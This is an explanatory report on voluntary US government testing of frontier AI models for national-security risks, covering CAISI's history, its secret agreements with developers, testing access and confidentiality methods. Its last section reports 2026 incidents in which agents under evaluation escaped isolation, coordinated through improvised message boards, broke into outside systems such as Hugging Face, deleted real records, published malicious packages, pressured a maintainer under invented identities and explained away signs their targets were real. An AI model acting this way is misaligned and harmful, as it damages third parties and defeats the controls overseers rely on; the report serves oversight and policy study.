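# Voluntary government testing of frontier AI models for national-security risks, and the role of the US AI Safety Institute

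## What is the US AI Safety Institute, and what does it test?

The US AI Safety Institute is a small testing office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Department of Commerce agency responsible for measurement and technical standards. The Biden administration founded it in 2023. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. Its staff test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, for abilities that could help someone attack computer networks or make a biological or chemical weapon. No federal law requires American developers to submit their models, but they do so by agreement, often before public release.

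### What a government test is for

Developers test their own models, but CAISI made a case for government involvement as well when it announced a new round of agreements with companies in May 2026. According to MeriTalk, it said that such work helps companies and government share information, prompts companies to improve their products voluntarily, and gives officials a clear picture of what AI can do and how international competition stands.

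Many of the people who know how weapons work, or how foreign intelligence services break into networks, work for governments and cannot share that secret knowledge with a company's testers. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argued in November 2026 that outside testing organisations have neither the capacity nor the security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a Democratic aide on the Senate Commerce Committee said that tests of whether a model can design a biological or nuclear weapon might need national-security expertise, while a private tester might be well placed to check whether AI agents deceive their operators.

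Capability tests measure what a model can do without safeguards, while safeguard tests measure how hard those safeguards are to get past. Safeguards include training that makes the model refuse, filters that block certain answers, and checks on who has an account. For example, a capability test might establish that a model can find a flaw in a bank's software and write a program to exploit it. If the public version refuses that request, safeguard testers try rewordings, false pretexts and technical tricks until it complies or they run out of time. The distinction matters because a developer can often fix a weak filter before release, but removing a skill from a trained model is much harder. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone who downloads them can remove most safeguards, so the capability result is more relevant.

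The cheapest capability test is an automated benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that a program gives to the model and then scores. In early 2026, CAISI circulated draft advice on running these benchmarks in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. But a benchmark score describes only the model, and the danger lies in what a person does with the model's help. "Uplift" is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than without it. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes human uplift studies as measurements of how AI changes people's performance relative to a status quo, typically through randomised controlled trials. One group gets the model, a comparison group gets, say, an ordinary internet connection, and the difference between their results is the uplift. A model can do very well on a written virology exam and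 still give little uplift if novices are held back by poor manual skills in the laboratory. Such trials are slow and expensive, which is one reason benchmarks remain so common. The institute now has a draft guide on evaluating uplift, which appears on NIST's list of news and is open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model before its developer releases it. This means the developer can fix problems the testers find before release, and the government gets some warning. It also means the testers work to a deadline they don't set.

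Under a voluntary arrangement, a company may decline testing and may release its model whatever the results. Congress could change either of these separately. It could require companies to submit models for testing but still let them decide whether to release them, or it could make release depend on the results. US federal practice so far does neither. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 asks for early access to certain models but expressly rules out licensing.

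### From company promises to a government office

The US arrangement for voluntary testing began with non-binding commitments that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made at the White House on 21 July 2023. The most relevant was to test models for security before release, partly through independent experts, with attention to biological and cyber risks and to wider effects on society. The companies also agreed to share information about risks with one another and with governments, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and let outsiders find and report flaws. The remaining commitments were to mark AI-generated content, publish what models can and cannot do, research harms such as bias and loss of privacy, and build AI to address large social problems. The companies did not promise to let a government agency do the testing, and no agency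 existed for that purpose at the time.

President Biden went further on 30 October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents demand information from industry. Developers of very large models had to tell the government about their training runs, how they protected the model weights, and the results of their own safety tests. The main threshold was 10^26 computing operations in training. Developers did not have to let officials test the models themselves. The order also instructed NIST to write testing guidelines, and the Energy Department to build tools for judging whether models could contribute to nuclear, biological or chemical threats.

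The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 to support the department's work under the order, according to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024). The institute therefore rested on a president's direction and a department's decision, without a vote in Congress.

The institute published its first full statement of purpose on 21 May 2024, under its first director, Elizabeth Kelly. *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024), a summary by the American National Standards Institute, listed broad risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. Akin Gump's *Commerce Secretary Releases AI Safety Strategy, Announces Plan for Global Cooperation* (2024) described a narrower practical plan: tests of advanced models, guidelines for evaluation, technical research, and a global scientific network linking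 AI safety institutes. In the US Department of Commerce's announcement, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said she hoped societies upholding "human rights, safety, and trust" would write the rules for AI. In August 2024 the institute announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. It also drafted guidelines for developers on preventing deliberate misuse of their models, and NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) invited comments on the second draft until March 2025.

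### Repeal, and two new names

Before that comment period closed, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the order behind the institute, on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term. The revocation ended the companies' duty to report, which was the only compulsory element in the American system. The institute and its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic remained in place, and voluntary testing continued.

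The institute's future was uncertain for some months. In February 2025, its staff were bracing for dismissals, according to Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025), though technical staff seemed likely to be spared, and the national-security work on frontier models continued. The administration left the institute out of the AI summit in Paris that month. In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a plan for a new name that kept the word "safety" and a draft press release that described largely the same responsibilities.

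On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from its name. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that for too long "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and said innovators would no longer be held back by such standards. Lutnick had been more relaxed a week earlier, in remarks relayed by ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The secretary said people want somewhere to go to learn whether anyone has checked a model and whether it is safe, and added, "we're not going to regulate it." The earlier remarks are probably the better guide to what the office does, because the institute tested models by consent and had not been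 regulating anyone.

The same statement set out CAISI's tasks:

- to be industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research;
- to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons;
- to assess American and foreign AI systems, including possible backdoors (hidden ways in) and other covert behaviour in systems from adversary countries;
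- to write guidelines for security and help industry with voluntary standards;
- to work out evaluation methods with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies;
- to represent the US abroad against what the department called burdensome and unnecessary foreign regulation.

Seven weeks later, on 23 July 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan, a list of recommended policies for federal agencies. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a hearing, describes CAISI's role in the plan. The centre was to lead the evaluation of national-security risks from frontier models. The list of weapons to consider now included chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive ones, and the evaluations would also cover new kinds of security vulnerability. CAISI was to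 build lasting evaluation programmes with national-security agencies and research institutions. The plan also gave it a part in research into how AI systems work and how people can keep control of them, intelligence on foreign AI projects, protection of critical infrastructure, a federal capacity to respond to AI incidents, and security standards for data centres that handle sensitive government work.

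CAISI became CAISSI because of an executive order on official vocabulary. Since 29 September 2026, according to ExecutiveGov, US agencies have had to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and documents other than statutes. NIST retitled its general AI page within a day or so. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the June 2025 task list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The new term does not imply that the models being tested are superintelligent in the usual sense of far exceeding human ability.

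### Did the testing change as much as the language?

Observers disagreed about what the 2025 renaming meant. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation saw the core mission continuing under a new name. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece carried by the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competition.

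Carvao has the stronger argument about the stated mission. Public safety and individual rights, two of the three concerns of 2024, are missing from the 2025 task list. The international role has nearly reversed, from building shared safety science with other countries to defending American companies against other countries' rules. The international network has also dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. CAISI still takes part; it hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025 and promised in NIST (2026) to keep advocating for US interests in the network. Its scrutiny of Chinese systems has also become prominent. In 2026 it assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, two Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

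MacKenzie's reading holds up better for the testing of American frontier models. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* judged that the core function, evaluating frontier models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, had stayed largely the same. Two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer, in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (summer 2026), that it was continuing the model testing and research it had done since the Biden years. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models not yet released, and that month it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the developers that give it access.

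This evidence is limited because it consists of reporters' judgements, accounts from unnamed insiders and a total supplied by the centre. The centre has published so few of its tests that outsiders can't compare the depth of one from 2024 with one from 2026. Still, all the available evidence indicates that the language changed a lot and the range of official concerns shrank, while the work on cyber, biological and chemical dangers continued. It helped that this work was the part of the old mission that both administrations could describe as national security.

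If anything, the range of tests has widened. In October 2026 the centre published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents, during training or testing, take actions nobody told them to take and undermine the controls around them. This danger comes from the model's own behaviour, whereas the 2025 list concentrated on what people might do with a model.

### The other agencies involved

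CAISI wrote those practices with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The NSA spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Under Executive Order 14409, its director decides which models count as especially dangerous for cybersecurity. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and the operators of power grids, hospitals and water systems defend themselves. The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, has the expertise on nuclear questions. CAISI's closest foreign counterpart is UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025). The two have an agreement to share research and testing.

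### Leadership, money and legal standing

The centre depends on the administration of the day. In April 2026 the White House forced out its director, Collin Burns, four days after Burns took over. Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had moved across the country and given up shares in Anthropic to take the job. Officials were worried about the Anthropic connection, according to a Washington Post report that Tom's Hardware cites. The administration was in open conflict with Anthropic at the time. In March the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons. Chris Fall had replaced Burns as director by early May.

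Such an office is hard to staff. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the experts who can test these models could easily earn more in the private sector, and that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* gives the budget as $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. The centre's regular funding therefore stayed flat while its duties grew and the models improved enormously. Transformer puts the money available in 2026 at about $15 million, because the centre is also drawing on a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. Transformer also reports that UK AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The American centre does have some very strong people,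 including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI (research on making models do what their developers intend).

As of the beginning of December 2026, the centre still has no statute of its own. In 2024 the House Science Committee approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would have authorised a similar centre, but it never became law. On 25 June 2026 the committee voted unanimously for another bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that it would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032 and rename the office again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Obernolte called the sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, acknowledging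 that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. In the Senate, Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced a bill with the same aim (S. 3952), co-sponsored by the Democrat Maria Cantwell.

In mid-September the committee's AI bills had still not reached the House floor. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte said then that they might be combined for a vote in December. On 24 November the Russian business daily Vedomosti reported in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) that Republicans hoped to pass a bill setting up the centre, now with $100 million a year, before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers and are keen to act on AI, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it was unclear what form that would take.

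At present a commerce secretary can rename the centre, rewrite its tasks or close it, and the White House can remove its director within a week. A law would make most of that harder, and the added security might make it easier for the centre to hire. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research group, expected the June bill to change fairly little else. He thought the centre would do roughly what it does now, somewhat better and on a somewhat larger scale. The bill would not require any company to submit a model or wait for the results, so the centre would still see American models before release only on terms their developers had agreed to.

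## What do developers and the government agree to?

Most of the terms on which American developers let the government test their models are secret. Neither the US institute nor any of the five companies that have signed with it has published an agreement. Outsiders have to rely on two official announcements, a spokesperson's remark, a Microsoft blog post and press reports.

### Two rounds of agreements

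The AI Safety Institute (AISI) announced its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2024. Each agreement gave the institute access to "major new models" before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. AISI and the companies would also research how to measure capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. AISI planned to work closely with the UK AI Safety Institute to suggest safety improvements to the companies. FedScoop pointed out that this went further than the voluntary commitments 16 companies had made to the White House, because officials would review the models themselves.

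On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* adds that CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. Nobody has disclosed which clauses changed. The tone of the announcements changed along with the institute's stated mission, and the 2026 text omits the British partners, who had a role in the 2024 text.

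The May announcement soon disappeared from the department's website. White House officials told CAISI to remove it while they completed Executive Order 14409, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal article. The wording survives partly because NIST also emailed it to subscribers. There is no sign that the agreements lapsed, and CAISI continued testing models.

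### Memoranda of understanding

The 2024 agreements are memoranda of understanding (MOUs), and they kept that form after the renegotiation. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), a spokesperson described the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships as "ongoing" and reflecting "updated MOUs". CAISI called its arrangements with the other three companies only "agreements". These are probably MOUs too, but no official has confirmed it.

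A memorandum of understanding records what two parties intend to do. Whether a court would enforce it depends on its wording, and many memoranda say that they are not enforceable. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) calls the two American memoranda non-binding. If that is right, either company could stop supplying models without owing the government anything, and the institute could stop testing them. Individual clauses can still be binding when the rest of a memorandum is not, as confidentiality clauses often are.

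The institute can also use a more formal arrangement, the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). It signed one with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for secure computation across organisations, according to NIST's *Announcement*. Under federal law, a government laboratory may contribute staff and equipment to a CRADA but no money, and the partners can settle in advance who will own any inventions. A CRADA with a developer would give joint research a firmer legal basis, but it is not designed to control when a company releases a product.

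### The known terms

The agreements allow CAISI to test models before and after release. Tests after release are useful because developers keep updating their models and users keep finding new ways around the safeguards. But NIST says the agreements "enable" these evaluations, which is weaker than a promise to submit every model. The 2024 phrase "major new models" is undefined, and it isn't clear who decides whether a model is major.

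According to NIST, developers "frequently" give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards for capability tests. These versions require special security measures. "Frequently" implies that developers sometimes supply only a version with its safeguards in place, and a low score may then partly reflect refusals rather than a lack of capability.

The agreements also support testing in classified environments, since officials can't type questions based on classified information into a company's ordinary systems. CAISI hasn't disclosed how often it runs such tests.

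When a company signs an agreement with CAISI, evaluators from other government agencies may also take part in the tests. They give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security experts that CAISI convenes from several agencies.

In September 2025, NIST reported that CAISI, working with UK AISI, had found security issues in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. NIST also reported that both companies had published accounts of the improvements they made in response.

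The agreements support information-sharing, but CAISI has not explained what its staff must keep confidential or for how long. The companies still have some protection, because the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority.

The last known term is flexibility. CAISI said the agreements leave enough room to respond quickly to advances in AI. This presumably lets it add a new kind of test without renegotiating, though loose terms are also harder to hold either side to.

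Microsoft has given the fullest account from a developer's side. Its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes joint work with CAISI on adversarial assessments, which probe a system for unexpected behaviour, routes to misuse and ways it can fail. The two will develop shared datasets and procedures for these tests. Microsoft also mentioned testing its frontier models but did not specify that this would happen before release, a detail that comes from NIST.

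### What the public record does not show

Several terms that would normally matter a great deal in such an arrangement are missing from everything the parties have made public:

- How much notice a developer must give. With a week's warning, testers can run automated benchmarks, but they can't organise a randomised trial of uplift.
- How long access lasts and how deep it goes. A good tester needs time to learn how to get the best out of an unfamiliar model, so a short test may understate what the model can do.
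- Whether the institute may publish its findings, and whether the company can object to them or edit them first.
- What happens after a bad result. Neither announcement mentions any duty to delay a release or fix a flaw. The government has other powers, such as the export controls it imposed on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, but those don't come from the testing agreements.
- How either side can leave, and what the testers must then do with the models and data they hold.

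Some of these points may be in the unpublished texts. Others may have been left to the goodwill of the people involved, which would fit the emphasis on flexibility. Freedom-of-information requests are the obvious way to find out, but the government has resisted a similar one. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for documents about the administration's voluntary AI testing framework, which is separate from the CAISI agreements. It reached an agreement with the government in September 2026, but in November the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

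### One test from start to finish

Official statements document only parts of the process, so any account of a complete test involves some guesswork. A typical test before release probably goes like this:

1. The developer tells the institute that a new model is nearly ready. This is inferred: the institute can't test an unreleased model it doesn't know about, but no official has described the notice.
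2. The two sides agree on which version to test, for which dangers and by what date. This is also inferred.
3. The developer provides access, often to a version with weaker safeguards or none. NIST has documented this step.
4. The institute's staff run the tests. NIST has confirmed that evaluators from other agencies may join them and that the agreements support classified work, though not how often either happens.
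5. The institute reports its findings to the developer. The 2024 announcement described this as a plan, and the September 2025 case shows that it has happened.
6. The developer decides what to fix and when to release the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have both documented fixes. That the release decision stays with the company is an inference from the voluntary nature of the scheme and the absence of any announced veto.
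7. The institute may test the model again after release. The agreements allow this, but CAISI has not described a regular schedule.

### More than 40 evaluations, few of them public

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, and it has announced no later total. NIST gave this figure right after a sentence about tests before release, tests after release and other research, so it is not a count of pre-deployment evaluations alone. The number of models tested may also be lower, since one model can go through several evaluations.

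Only a handful of the results are public, including an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek that Axios mentions. In June 2026, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented Executive Order 14409, Hindustan Times reported. Members of Congress began asking about the halt in August. It was still in place on 8 November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). By then Chris Fall had resigned as director after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. The centre still publishes guidance, such as its October practices for incidents with AI agents, so the halt seems to apply only to findings about particular models. The halt also shows that a right to publish, if the agreements contain one, would be of little use without the administration's approval.

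Developers' own safety reports do little to fill the gap. Transformer found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had discovered, but none from CAISI. Outsiders can't tell whether CAISI found less or reported its findings privately or in classified form.

### The British arrangements

Britain also relies on voluntary access, but it has published some of its memoranda. In December 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the parent department of UK AISI, released its *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), most of which deals with public services, education and scientific research. In half a sentence, Google DeepMind commits to giving UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". The parties don't define "priority" or specify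 access before release. The memorandum lasts 36 months and doesn't commit either party to spend money. The parties call it voluntary and not legally binding, and they agree that signing it will neither help nor harm Google in competition for government contracts.

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (July 2025) is vaguer still. The parties mention an existing partnership with UK AISI and suggest they may add a programme for sharing technical information, but they make no promise about access to models. Britain also has an agreement with Anthropic, which the government announced in February 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic*.

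Any detailed written terms for British testing must therefore be in another document. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, referred to "long-standing arrangements to test models from major AI developers" in a letter to a parliamentary committee, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced in October 2026 that the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon and other recent models. This testing is based on voluntary agreements that provide access before deployment, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

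These loose arrangements have produced a lot of testing. UK AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models by the time of its first trends report, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says*. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes a separate research memorandum between the two that provides for joint publications. But British access depends on the companies and, increasingly, on Washington. In September 2026, during a dispute over foreign access, UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release but not Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. A month earlier, Narayan had defended the voluntary system without ruling out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

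### Developers outside the agreements

In May 2026 Tom's Hardware wrote that all five major American frontier developers now took part. That count leaves out Meta and Amazon, which both signed the 2023 White House commitments. CAISI named neither company in its announcements, which is fairly good evidence that they had no testing agreement in May 2026. It is weaker evidence about the months since, because the centre has made little public.

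Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attended the September 2026 meeting after which President Trump presented a voluntary safety pact, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). The pact is not a testing agreement. ABC News reported that Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" and that, as of early November, the administration had not explained how it would check on them.

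CAISI has announced no agreement with a Chinese developer either, but it doesn't need one to test models with public weights, such as those from DeepSeek and Z.ai. It can run them on its own machines, with no notice period or feedback meeting. But anyone else can download the weights on the same day, so by the time CAISI finds a problem, the developer can't fix the copies already in circulation.

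## How can a dangerous model be tested safely?

An unreleased American model needs more careful handling than a Chinese one whose weights are already public. The developer wants to keep its weights and methods from rivals and foreign spies. The government needs to protect its test questions, because some are classified and others, about pathogens or explosives, would be dangerous if they leaked. Outsiders also need protection, because AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out a task on their own) can now spend hours moving through networks during a test. Testers underrated this danger until the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents under test had broken into other organisations' systems.

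Steps that protect one party often expose another. For example, if a developer copies its model onto a government computer, the government's questions stay secret, but thieves have a second place to steal the weights from.

### How much access testers get

The least access a developer can give testers is the public interface, the same website or programming connection (API) that customers use. This exposes only what the developer already sells. Testers can check whether the finished product's safeguards hold, but they can't easily tell whether a model lacks a skill or is refusing to show it. Their questions also go to the company's servers. According to three Google researchers (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*), outside testers have long relied on contracts and promises not to log prompts to protect their questions. Testers then have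 to trust the company to keep its word.

Testers can see much more of what a model can do when its safeguards are off, though "off" can mean different things. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the models ran without the usual filters and monitoring but kept their safety training. Anthropic sometimes also tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training. Removing safeguards also sharply increases the danger to outsiders. After its own incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise computer infrastructure during a hacking test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran the model with ChatGPT's normal software and standing instructions. Testers who remove such protections therefore work with a considerably more dangerous system than the product customers use, and anyone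 who stole their login would have access to it too.

A developer can also let testers read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. This can help them see why a model failed a task, for example whether it lacked the knowledge or recognised the test and held back. Developers often hide the full reasoning from customers, partly because competitors could train their own models on it.

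A model's written reasoning can mislead. In one of the 2026 incidents, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems, and the company at first took this at face value. Its researchers later re-ran the model from various points in the record, editing the evidence it saw each time. They found that stronger signs that the systems were real made little difference to its actions, and that it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They had to be able to restart the model at will to learn this, because the transcript alone wouldn't have shown it. Anthropic has since promised METR, an independent evaluation organisation, wide access to transcripts and to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information.

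Testers who have a model's weights on government machines can do nearly everything the developer can, including retraining the model to remove its refusals and examining its internal activity. They can also ask it classified questions without sending them to a company. But a single breach of a government network could let someone steal the weights, which are the developer's most valuable asset. The known terms of CAISI's agreements don't mention handing over weights. Theft isn't a concern for models whose weights are already public, and in March 2026 NIST was looking for contractors to host such models for CAISI's evaluations, according to CDO Magazine's *NIST Seeks Industry Partners to Host Open-Weight AI Models* (2026).

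### Keeping both sides' secrets

According to Isaac and colleagues, high-stakes tests required either the evaluator to give the developer its questions or the developer to give the evaluator its model weights. Even harmless questions need to be kept secret, because a model that has trained on them will score higher than its abilities justify.

In August 2026 Google announced a pilot of what it calls a double-blind evaluation, which avoids this choice. The model and the questions both go into an enclave, a part of a computer that the hardware seals off even from the people running the machine. This hides the weights from the tester and the questions from Google, and each side can check cryptographically that its material stays private. The pilot tested a Gemini Flash Lite model, one of Google's smaller, cheaper models. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary,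 frontier-class AI model* credits the unpublished questions to Singapore's AI Safety Institute and MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks.

CAISI took no part in the pilot, but in March 2026 it entered a research agreement with OpenMined, whose PySyft software the pilot used. PySyft lets researchers analyse private data without seeing or copying them, according to ExecutiveGov. CAISI and OpenMined planned to study how to evaluate AI when the model, the data or the benchmark must stay confidential, for reasons that could include national security, according to NIST. There was no working service yet. The method probably suits a fixed list of questions better than a long test of an agent, where testers want to watch the agent and adjust their approach.

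In July 2026, NIST opened a testbed called AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which protects only the test questions. Developers volunteer their models, and AITE runs them on sequestered data, which PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes as inaccessible to the developers. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the first tasks deal with quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and events in videos. None of these tests dangerous capabilities, and the programme belongs to NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division, not to CAISI (NIST, 2026). It gives NIST practice in keeping test data secret, which may be useful to CAISI later.

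Testing in classified facilities resolves the conflict in the government's favour. If the test questions can't leave the facility, the developer has to bring the model in, either as a copy on government machines or on a server that the developer runs under government security rules. The developer may then learn that its model failed but not which question it failed on, which makes the flaw harder to fix.

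### Agents that left their tests in 2026

Keeping a test confidential doesn't stop an agent from attacking outsiders during it. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or evaluation, and about half reached an outside party, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. The Mitiga security executive who wrote the article thinks the true number is probably over 80, but that is a personal tally.

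In the best-documented case, in July, OpenAI was running several models with reduced safeguards on a very hard set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts how they got around both restrictions, exchanged messages through a shared internal service and searched other people's systems for answers. The main victim was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained limited private data and credentials for its internal messaging. They also used accounts on four other services, according to OpenAI's update to the first disclosure (2026).

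Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own and disclosed it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI then locked away the research model that had done most of the damage, delayed training runs and tightened its isolation and monitoring. It reported no effect on its own customers' data.

OpenAI had missed several warnings. One of its teams noticed forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the agents' improvised message board, but the people on call decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July OpenAI rebuilt the shared service after an outage and resumed testing, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board. Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter to OpenAI that the company still hadn't said how often its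 models had reached the internet during earlier training and tests.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents, the earliest from April, and later found a fourth from January. All four occurred in "capture the flag" exercises, where a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. An outside partner, Irregular, had built the environments. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

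In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. One of those systems was at a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further in. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real. That it stopped was partly luck, because it usually carried on when Anthropic re-ran it from earlier points. Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations on 23 July and began notifying the victims four days later. The two it could reach hadn't noticed anything.

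Anthropic originally considered these incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures. But it later found that the models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. Anthropic still thinks that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents.

The British government's testers at UK AISI also had an incident, after they deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools. UK AISI was testing seven models on two cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the worst case, an agent invented several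 identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. OpenAI reported that one of its model's two actions, which exposed a server to the public internet, did not work as the model intended.

UK AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the runs within about an hour. It found no real-world harm but conceded that some attempts had failed only narrowly. It notified GitHub (the code-sharing site involved) and other affected parties, and began checking older tests for similar behaviour.

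The breach of an Australian health data portal was different because the task had nothing to do with hacking. In June 2026, OpenAI's models were looking up answers and statistics about Australia in what the company called an internal evaluation. One agent got past restrictions on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government website with figures on health spending. Whiteman, Gold and Saltman report in *‘Extreme concern’ over first known AI hack of a government system* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent read public and non-public files and wrote some of its own. OpenAI found that the models had accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names, but no patient records.

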